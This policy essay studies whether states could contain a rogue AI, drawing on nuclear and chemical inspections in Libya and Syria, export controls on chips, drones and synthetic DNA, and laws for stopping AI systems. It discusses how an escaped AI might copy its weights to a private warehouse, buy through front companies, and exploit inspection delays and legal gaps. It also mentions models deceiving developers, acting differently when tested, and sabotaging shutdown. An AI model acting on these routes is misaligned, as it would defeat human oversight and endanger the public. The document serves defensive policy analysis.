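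At a nuclear site, IAEA inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, install cameras and seal containers. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, but they don't keep anyone out. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol must also let the IAEA visit places they haven't declared, usually at a day's notice.

The chemical weapons treaty goes further on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. But the host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter. Four and a half days is plenty of time to move an AI, though it is short for dismantling a chemical factory. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member asked for such an inspection.

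The inspectors carry no weapons. Host-state officials meet them at the airport, escort them to the site and keep them safe. If a guard refuses to open the gate, the inspectors can only report it, and other governments then have to decide whether to bargain, impose sanctions or go to the UN Security Council.

### Ten drums in southern Libya

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but uranium remained in a store in the south. After the 2011 revolution, the country split between rival authorities, and the store was outside the recognised government's control. The IAEA routinely monitored it using commercial satellite images, according to The Media Line's *Libyan Military Says It Found Missing Uranium*.

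When inspectors reached the store in March 2023, they found that ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were missing. The pictures had not revealed the loss. TRT World's *IAEA says tonnes of uranium missing from Libya site beyond govt control* reports that the inspectors had planned the visit for 2022 but postponed it because of the security situation.

Two days later the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander who opposed the government in Tripoli, announced that they had the drums. A spokesman said the drums had turned up barely five kilometres from the store and suggested that a Chadian group had stolen them, thinking they held weapons, according to TRT World's *Haftar's militia claims it found uranium reported missing by IAEA in Libya*. Libya Security Monitor's *IAEA inspectors locate most of the missing uranium in southern Libya* (2023) reports that IAEA inspectors returned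 on 21 March and saw the uranium going back into storage, though a relatively small amount was still missing.

This was lucky. If the spokesman was right, the thieves had no use for what they took and left it nearby. A rogue AI's helpers would know the value of their servers and would have had the whole postponement to move them.

### Syria's chemical sites, before and after Assad

Syria has had one government that would not cooperate fully with inspectors and another that wanted to cooperate but couldn't always keep them safe. The country joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, under President Bashar al-Assad, shortly after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

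Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. By 2021 the government had amended it 17 times in response to investigators' discoveries, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). That summer the government said Israeli missiles had hit a former production site and destroyed two gas cylinders that were crucial evidence in the investigation of a suspected chlorine attack. The OPCW sent three letters asking about the damage and got no answer.

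After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors in. Besides the 26 locations on the old list, the inspectors now had information about more than 100 others that might be connected with chemical weapons. But a civil society speaker told the United Nations Security Council in March 2026 that the new government had no institutional knowledge of what Assad had built. Some of the suspected sites were in dangerous areas, and Syria's delegate named mines and outside attacks among the obstacles, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

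The delay had consequences near Aleppo. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a site there, but the visit didn't take place until 27 January 2026, partly because the inspectors had to wait for safe conditions. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says the Syrian officials escorting the team reported that the cylinders were gone and that they didn't know where. The next day the authorities said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard. Inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders. They also found more than a dozen large storage containers that had been emptied but could still be sampled.

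The tip was good, and the government seems to have been willing, but nobody kept the site secure in the five months before the visit. Servers are easier to move than gas cylinders and leave no chemical traces to sample.

All OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) connects the evacuation with the US-Israeli war against Iran, which had begun on 28 February. Inspections stopped until security improved. When a team returned in early May, it found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions at several sites, along with thousands of pages of documents, the OPCW reported that month. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, credited both the government's support and the better security, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical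 Weapons*.

In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article from the Syrian state news agency, adds that in early November a team identified what it believes to be more weapons equipment.

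The treaty and the organisation stayed the same throughout. Inspectors found the bombs once they had a government that wanted them found and roads they could travel safely, and neither condition alone had been enough.

### Counting chips in a data centre

Proposals for an international AI agreement often borrow from these arrangements. The proposal by Barnett and colleagues includes periodic audits, in which inspectors compare a data centre's chips with the inventory, and continuous oversight by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras.

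An audit need not cover every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips and somebody has secretly moved 100 of them, or 1 percent, to another building. If an inspector checks 300 places at random, the chance that she finds at least one empty is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses where to look and can enter every room. If the guards decide which racks she sees, they can hide missing chips. Even if she finds every chip, she won't know from that what the chips are running.

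Barnett and colleagues give such inspections their top grade, but the grade covers only technology. Inspections can be technically feasible in a country where nobody can get inspectors safely to the building. One plan they discuss would begin with an emergency response after substantial harm and then monitor computing worldwide. The plan would require a working government, or a substitute for one, wherever there are enough chips to matter.

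In another plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, states threaten sabotage to deter each other from building destabilising AI. Sabotage doesn't require the host's permission, but the threat is aimed at governments, and a government can comply only if it can stop the project. Both plans therefore assume a functioning host state.

The assumption matters less for chip factories. Only a few dozen plants make highly advanced chips, and Barnett and colleagues expect that satellite pictures and electricity monitoring could confirm that one of these huge plants had shut down. Outsiders can't use the same remote methods to confirm that a busy data centre is doing harmless work.

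### Bombing a site without looking inside

A foreign government that can't get inspectors into a building may decide to destroy it. Israel bombed Syria's secret Al-Kibar reactor in 2007, and after Assad fell it struck known chemical weapons stockpiles so that radicals couldn't take them. Flatoff reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said the airstrikes were one of the things that complicated the search for what remained, and that he did not believe Syria could ever produce a completely accurate declaration. Syria's representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the work completely and led to cancelled visits (*The situation in the Middle East*, in the United Nations transcript). Syria has an interest in blaming Israel, but Turkey and Pakistan had also complained in January that the strikes were impeding the inspectors.

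The reactor's uranium remained in Syria after the attack. Ya Libnan's *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching one storage location, "Site 99", for two years, and that Israeli officials said it held material from the project. On 17 July 2026 the Syrian government disclosed nuclear material to the IAEA and invited its inspectors, who visited several undeclared sites in August. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) reports that the agency then placed 73 tons of uranium, 55 of them in fuel rods, under its safeguards, 19 years after the bombing.

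Outsiders can thus do most of the work of finding a suspicious site and watching its exterior, and with enough force they can also wreck it. To find out what it contains, experts need time inside. Outsiders can provide the experts, but they can't get them in without the host state's permission or an armed operation. Anything inspectors find also has to be guarded after they leave. Syria's foreign minister said that the uranium would stay in the country's own custody, so Syrian guards will have to protect it.

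## Who can keep robots, drones and laboratory materials out of its hands?

A workshop or laboratory needs equipment before it can do harm, and much of that equipment comes from abroad. Foreign suppliers and their governments can therefore act earlier than any inspector, and without permission from the buyer's state. Blocking procurement is the one physical check that outsiders can largely carry out alone, but they lose most of that power once the goods arrive.

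Governments' main tool is end-use control, which ties the sale or export of goods to a stated user and purpose and includes checks that the statement is true. These controls were designed against hostile armies and weapons programmes, but a rogue AI buying through a front company would have to get past them too.

### One fermenter, from factory to laboratory

Vaccine factories and makers of biological weapons can both use fermenters, which are steel tanks for growing microbes. The Australia Group, a group of some forty governments that coordinate their export rules for chemical and biological goods, lists sealed fermenters of 20 litres or more. Suppose a European manufacturer receives an order for a 100-litre model from a small vaccine company in a distant port city.

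| Check | Who performs it | Can it work without the host state? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier screening | The manufacturer and its dealers | Yes |
| Export licence | The supplier state | Yes |
| End-use certificate | The buyer signs, and the host government sometimes confirms | In part |
| Shipping documents | The exporter, freight companies and customs services | Yes, until the goods arrive |
| Customs inspection | Customs officers at each port | Only at ports elsewhere |
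| Domestic licence | The host state's health or biosafety agency | No |
| Post-delivery visit | Officials of the supplier state, or the manufacturer's staff | Rarely |

The manufacturer's sales staff look up the buyer, ask what it plans to grow and check whether its address is a laboratory or a flat. They can turn the order down without giving a reason. If they accept it, their government's licensing office checks the buyer against its watch lists and intelligence reports. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 62 days to process the roughly 30,500 applications it handled in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A refusal makes the shipment illegal, whether or not the host state agrees.

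An end-use certificate is a signed promise about who will use the goods and for what, usually with a ban on resale. A front company can sign one as easily as an honest buyer, so some rules require the buyer's government to vouch for the sale. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets its members sell certain industrial chemicals to a country outside the treaty only if that country certifies the users and purposes. A collapsed state may have no ministry left to do this, so the sale should fall through. Collapse can therefore make such goods harder to import openly, which gives an AI more reason to buy through a front company in a neighbouring country.

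Freight companies and customs services can compare the shipping papers with the order and notice if a fermenter is being sent to a furniture importer. Customs officers in the exporting country can hold the crate. The Bureau reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in its 2025 fiscal year. Officers at a port where the crate changes ships can open it if their government cooperates. Once the ship docks at its destination, only the host state's customs officers can lawfully open the crate, and they may be bribed or absent.

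Officers also have to recognise what they find, which is much harder with a vial than with a steel tank. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it. It attributes the country's record of interceptions more to luck than to design.

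The host state's biosafety agency can refuse the vaccine company permission to keep dangerous organisms, or withdraw that permission later. No foreign agency can take over this check, because somebody local has to close a laboratory that keeps operating without a licence.

### Why a visit needs the host's consent

International law forbids a state to enforce its laws on another state's territory without permission. An American official checking whether the fermenter is where the buyer said it was therefore has no power to force entry, and neither do the international inspectors. The occupant can turn the official away unless the local authorities require access.

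The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) describes how such a visit works. An analyst picks a risky shipment, and the Bureau notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges the visit with the American embassy and the host government, goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence. The result is "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified". A visit is "unverified" if the user won't cooperate, the officer can't enter the building or nobody can find the company.

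In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94, or about one in seven, unverified. The Bureau can put an unverified buyer on a watch list and make its next purchase harder, but it cannot get the goods back.

These results don't show what share of all goods is diverted, because analysts choose which shipments to check based on their concerns. The same is true of the State Department's separate checks on defence exports. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a little under a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable.

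Visits are also rare. The Bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after delivery. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks, and in a collapsed state the American embassy may be closed.

For China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-delivery checks against 9,349,553 exports over five years, or one for every

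9,349,553 ÷ 642 ≈ 14,600 exports.

That ratio makes the gap look worse than it is, since most exports are harmless. It is more worrying that 23 of the 642 checks never took place, and that the Bureau's managers learned this only from the audit. This was a failure by the supplier state, and better management could fix it. But however well the Bureau is managed, it can't check a site if the host state lets the occupant refuse entry.

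### How much gets through

The best figures on leakage concern AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total. Almost 300,000 of the 660,000 come from public allegations, most of which have not been tested in court, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. CNAS, the Washington think tank behind the chip authorisation plan, had estimated in 2025 that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI based part of its method on that work, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

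In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them, Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* says the defendants allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, which would mean that inspectors did visit but were shown the wrong equipment.

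Manufacturers sometimes inspect customers' sites themselves, under a contract with the customer rather than an agreement between governments. One broker said a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff. Nvidia also counted the equipment of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's count came to the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Nvidia's staff could count what Megaspeed showed them, but searching for the rest would have required police with a warrant.

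US law does little to control chips once they reach China. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal there, and reporters have found dozens of dealers doing it. Only the Chinese government could ban these sales. According to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, the conditions on licensed sales may also be hard to enforce, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security lacks jurisdiction in China.

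China's demand is far larger than a rogue AI's might be, which makes the AI's purchases harder to stop. If the forty servers in the warehouse example had eight chips each, they would contain

40 × 8 = 320 chips,

or about one two-thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate. One Chinese dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time. Controls that let through 660,000 chips can still slow down a country, because they raise prices and limit supply, but they would hardly inconvenience a buyer who needs one ordinary delivery.

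Russia has obtained many restricted goods through third countries. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies barred exports to Russia of many goods with both civilian and military uses. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield were only about a tenth lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. A company in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong could buy a part legally and resell it to Russia. Supplier states can sanction such a reseller on their own, but another company can take over the trade unless the third country stops the goods from leaving.

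Sanctioning resellers also requires finding them. The inspector general's Russia audit describes analysts searching millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets. One analyst searched the previous 12 months of transactions, while another went back as far as five years. The Bureau opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus during the audited period and had closed seven, since an investigation generally takes four or five years.

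The Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of its coast, come closer to the position of an AI in a collapsed state. United Nations investigators have found commercial engines and electronics from several countries in their drones. In 2016, at the request of Yemen's recognised government, the UN began inspecting cargo ships bound for Houthi-held ports from a base in Djibouti. Outsiders can therefore do some of a host state's customs work before a ship arrives. But parts kept coming by other routes. In July 2025, US Central Command announced that Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis had intercepted more than 750 tons of weapons and equipment, including hundreds of drone engines. This seizure depended on armed Yemenis, not just outside inspectors. Nobody knows how much arrived in other shipments, so we can't work out from this seizure what share gets through.

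### Drones and robots

Export lists cover drones by what they can do. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, a drone that can fly beyond its operator's sight generally needs a licence if it can stay up for an hour. One that can stay up for half an hour is also listed if it can take off and fly steadily in strong gusts. Most consumer drones fall below these limits. China, which makes most of them, has since September 2024 banned the export of any civilian drone that the exporter knows is for military use or terrorism. That ban does not cover a dealer who has been deceived about the drone's use, for instance one who believes he is supplying an animation studio.

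The Bureau's list of convictions includes a man sentenced to 14 months in prison in a case about drones sent to Mexico to help drug smugglers. He was convicted of conspiracy to distribute heroin and fentanyl, and the entry lists no export charge. Police could arrest him because drugs are illegal. If someone had sent the same drones to help a rogue AI, prosecutors might have had nothing to charge that person with.

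The Wassenaar list covers very few robots. It includes those built for places with explosive munitions or intense radiation, or for altitudes above 30 kilometres. A factory arm or a humanoid robot normally needs no export licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted buyer.

Manufacturers nevertheless know more about robots than about drones. A large factory arm weighs hundreds of kilograms, and the manufacturer or a dealer often installs it, trains the staff and supplies spare parts. These companies could refuse a suspicious customer or stop servicing the machine, though stopping service would take effect slowly, as with other delivered goods. Refusing the sale would matter more to an AI that needed thousands of robots to replace its human helpers, because only a few companies could fill such an order and all of them would notice it.

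No authority checks most drones and robots after delivery. A helper can drive sixty camera drones from one town to another without needing a permit that police could check.

### Chemicals, pathogens and synthetic DNA

Controls on laboratory materials are much stricter, though uneven. Chemical precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, may need an export licence, and the chemical weapons treaty requires members to declare many of the factories that make or use them. Some precursors also have large legitimate markets in plastics or pesticides, so a factory's order may look normal to the exporter. Inspectors in the host country have to check how much the factory uses.

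Organisations that supply dangerous pathogens normally ask the customer for a permit from the customer's own authorities. This stops direct orders from a country with nobody to issue permits, but it doesn't remove pathogens already in local laboratories and hospitals. Some of those laboratories may not have a licence, as was the case with one in Reedley, California.

Supplier screening is most developed for synthetic DNA. A laboratory can order a DNA sequence online, and a company makes it and mails it. Companies that screen compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Until recently, screening was voluntary for American companies, and those that skipped it saved money. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article by one supplier in The Scientist, argues that screening must become mandatory, and that it must also improve because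 AI can design dangerous sequences unlike any in the databases.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, who have to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that a federal standards agency has verified;
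- verify their customers;
- report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. They must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. Such a machine could enforce a check in a country with no working government, much as a chip with an expiring permit could. But the rule applies only to buyers with federal money. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule excludes machines already in use and applies only in the United States. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines, but the policy doesn't require it.

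Companies that sell only to private customers can continue as before, though two bills in Congress would extend screening to them. California's governor signed a state law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy (2026). The bill's May version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), barred manufacturers from selling benchtop machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal screening framework, which the federal government has since replaced.

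Screening could spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers. Suppliers with no customers in any of these places do not have that incentive.

It is unclear how long screening will remain effective. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of DNA and benchtop suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Yet Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say advances in AI and DNA assembly have already made current methods insufficient by themselves. They want better screening and more attention to other suppliers, such as contract laboratories. They also know of nobody who works full-time on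 securing benchtop machines.

They also prioritize passing signs of misuse to the police, which they consider increasingly important alongside refusals. A refused buyer still has its money and laboratory, and can try other suppliers. A report gives investigators a name and a delivery address, which may lead them to the laboratory before another company accepts the order. Under the new policy, these reports go to federal authorities such as the FBI. If the laboratory is in a collapsed state, the FBI may have nobody there to pass them to.

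### Goods that no list covers

An AI might avoid all these controls by buying only ordinary goods. Its helpers could buy most of the items in the warehouse example from local shops. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to the nuclear material and chemical precursors that states already track. The comparison works best for new chips. Used chips are harder to track, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that confirming obsolete chips are out of service has no simple technical solution.

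The "catch-all" rules in export law are a partial answer. American and European exporters need a licence even for unlisted goods if they know the buyer wants them for certain weapons programmes. Governments could add rogue AIs to the forbidden users, but an exporter would still have to know, or at least suspect, that it was dealing with one, and a shop selling a generator for cash would have no reason to ask who the buyer was.

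Lists help when a project needs something rare. An AI that wanted a laboratory for dangerous pathogens, or ten thousand new chips, would have to deal with suppliers that know their customers, and each refusal would delay it. Lists are nearly useless against a small site with common equipment, and investigators have to find the buyer first.

Police in a functioning state can stop deliveries once they know the address, whether or not the goods are on a list of restricted goods. A government acting from abroad can block ordinary goods only by cutting off a whole area, as Thailand tried with eleven kinds of goods bound for Myanmar, and this deprives everyone else who lives there.

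## Do working states have the legal power and the speed to act?

Police in a functioning state can hold a lorry or seize a server once they know where it is, but only if the law allows it and they have the evidence the law requires. They also have to act before the AI copies itself elsewhere. If working states usually can't meet these conditions, a rogue AI gains less from operating in a collapsed state than the comparison so far suggests.

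### What AI laws let officials stop

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined the question in *The Law of Stop*, which he revised in October 2026. He describes an AI agent as a model that produces text and an ordinary program that turns the text into actions, such as sending an email. The model and the program often run on different companies' servers. He identifies six sites where someone could interrupt such an agent.

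| Site | Who usually controls it | What a stop there can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The program may switch to another tool |
| The program's server | That company or a cloud provider | Somebody can start the program again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The developer | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
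| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | A utility or the data centre | Messages, payments and changes already made elsewhere |

Perez then searched forty statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies for binding powers or duties to stop AI. Seven contained one: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, a Vietnamese law, and two instruments each from China and South Korea. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws apply to a system in operation. The Californian law, by contrast, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels.

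Those three laws differ in how much power they give officials. The EU act requires a stop button on high-risk systems but doesn't allow any public authority to press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to shut a system down to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no institution exists to use it. Vietnam's agencies can require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national ones.

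None of the forty instruments covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, which matter most once a rogue AI runs a copy of itself on its own machines. But Perez left out laws that are not mainly about AI, and police can search a warehouse without an AI law.

### Ordinary police and emergency powers

If a rogue AI breaks into computers or pays with stolen cards, police have the evidence of a crime they need to get a search warrant. Criminal laws punish people, so it probably helps that police would not know at first whether a person was behind it. In urgent cases, American police can also enter without a warrant to protect someone inside or stop the destruction of evidence, and English police can do so to save a life or prevent serious damage to property.

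Courts have approved action against harmful software too. In April 2011 an American court let the government take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send those computers a command to stop running the malware. *The Law of Stop* cautions that such operations can begin only after investigators have found the infrastructure, and the harm may continue until then.

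Emergency laws give governments broader powers, but they were written for other kinds of disaster. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary rules, including rules for confiscating or destroying property, if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare. The rules lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them. An AI disrupting hospitals would fit the Act's definition of an emergency, but one that had only rented a building and bought servers might not. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

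American electricity law has a similar gap. The energy secretary can give orders to utilities and grid operators once the president has declared a "grid security emergency". That term covers an electronic attack on the grid, or the imminent danger of one, but not a customer who merely uses the power for something dangerous. The Texas law on disconnecting data centres applies only during power shortages. Colgan and colleagues concluded that American officials could not lawfully cut the power to a dangerous AI fast enough.

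Legislatures know how to write faster powers. *The Law of Stop* compares two American examples. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant; the Labor Secretary has to ask a court to do it. The environmental regulator can issue its own order against dangerous pollution, lasting up to 60 days, when there is no time to sue. A similar power over servers and electricity would be new for AI, but it would take a familiar legal form.

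General law is therefore probably enough to deal with one suspicious building once the AI has done something that looks like a crime. It is weakest before then, and when several companies have to act together. In 2008, antivirus firms, internet registries and others had to cooperate to contain the Conficker computer worm. One participant later said their coalition couldn't force anyone to do anything, "because they'd quit".

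### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what happens when AI causes harm. He took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each one independently. He dropped 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it.

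Of the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers imposed 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system accounted for only 32. Public authorities were thus responsible for

58 + 41 = 99 stops,

or about 41 percent.

In 340 of the cases where no stop occurred, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, which Perez classified as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. On these figures, better laws look like the main remedy.

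In the cases closest to a rogue AI, however, technology was usually the missing element. This was true of 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm and 30 of the 35 cases that involved agents, meaning systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. A new emergency power would have achieved little in those cases without a working way to stop the system.

That is good evidence that the problem isn't purely legal, but it doesn't show that police lack the means to seize a server. Twenty-three of the 30 agent cases concerned vehicles or robots. In a typical technical gap, a car could not recognise a hazard in time to brake, but officers could still have towed it away afterwards. Of the 51 physical cases, 18 involved chatbots, mostly linked to self-harm or bad medical advice. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled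 away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Corrected for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from guessing. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had registered in advance and decided many hard cases himself. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

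One of his rules counts deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the law mainly lacks a duty to remove them. Reclassifying as technical the cases where this rule settled a disagreement between the models would lower the legal share from 80 to 68 percent. The true effect could be larger, because both models also applied the rule in hundreds of cases where they agreed. The database also contains only reported incidents. Stops that prevent harm rarely make the news, so the 80 percent probably overstates how often intervention fails.

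### Two bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a running system shut down. According to a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office supporting his bill, no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. In early October the bill was still with a House subcommittee and had one cosponsor, according to *The Law of Stop*. It will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

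Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company runs the system, offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. For instance, the secretary could act if a system sabotaged a shutdown, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, starting with limits on access or computing power where those are enough. The company would carry out the orders, and officials could check the result with on-site inspections.

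These conditions make the bill useful before an AI escapes and much less useful afterwards. If a model copied its own weights to a warehouse, the secretary could order the developer to shut down the copies on its own servers. The warehouse copy would have no paying customers and no covered company to receive the order. The bill also gives the secretary no power over cloud companies, chips or electricity. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have extended shutdown duties to some operators of computing clusters.

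*The Law of Stop* notes that Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, but that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could give ministers power over data centres. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would regulate data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner. Ministers could direct a regulated company to act when a threat to its systems endangered national security.

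A direction of this kind might work against an AI renting space in a large commercial data centre. Against an AI with its own building it would hardly ever apply, because at 10 kilowatts per server the higher threshold is

10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 servers,

or 25 times as many as in the warehouse example. A front company would also have little reason to obey a letter, so police would still need a warrant to go in.

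### When does a warning become an emergency?

Officials who have the power to act still have to decide when to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no common way for governments to recognise such an incident. Detection depended largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. The study recommends a shared definition, regular exercises and better tracking of computing resources. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

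California and New York have since passed laws that define a "critical safety incident", which can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. But *The Law of Stop* points out that neither law specifies what the authority should do with the report or ensures that it has the expertise and legal power to intervene.

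The former officials and analysts in RAND's exercises on a rogue AI crisis had trouble working out who was attacking. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A president might order retaliation against China if it seemed responsible, but would need its help to contain a rogue AI. Many players thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

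Uncertainty about the attacker matters less when police act in their own country. They can seize a server that is being used to attack a hospital before they know whether a spy, a criminal or an AI controls it, and examining the server may help them find out. A foreign government acting alone has a harder choice, because it could start a conflict with the wrong country.

Rehearsal may help officials act in time. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The button was available both times, so the reminder may have made the difference, though two incidents are weak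 evidence and an escalator is far simpler than an AI.

### Minutes for the software, days for the state

| Action | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying a one-terabyte model over a fast line | 13 minutes |
| Approving an emailed warrant in one Kansas county | Under 15 minutes |
| Disconnecting a 260-megawatt Texas data centre in a grid emergency | Up to 30 minutes |
| Withdrawing Anthropic's models under the June 2026 order | Under 5 hours |
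| Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States after its second crash | 3 days |
| Tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents | 4 days, by Perez's count |
| Reporting a serious incident under the EU's AI Act | 2 to 15 days allowed |
| Raiding CyberBunker after tapping its cable | About 4 years |

The Kansas figure comes from US Chief Justice John Roberts, who mentioned it in a 2013 case about blood tests for drunk drivers. Those warrants are routine, and a judge would want longer to consider a request to seize servers based on what their software might do. Police also need time to gather a team and reach the building. A raid within a few hours is realistic if the police already have the address and solid evidence.

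The fastest government actions in the table were all against known targets. Most of the delay comes before the target is identified, while people work out what is happening and where. Even the 737 MAX, whose location and maker everyone knew, kept flying in the United States for two days after China had grounded it. The American regulator then grounded it before anyone had established the cause of the crashes. Stopping a rogue AI would require the same kind of decision.

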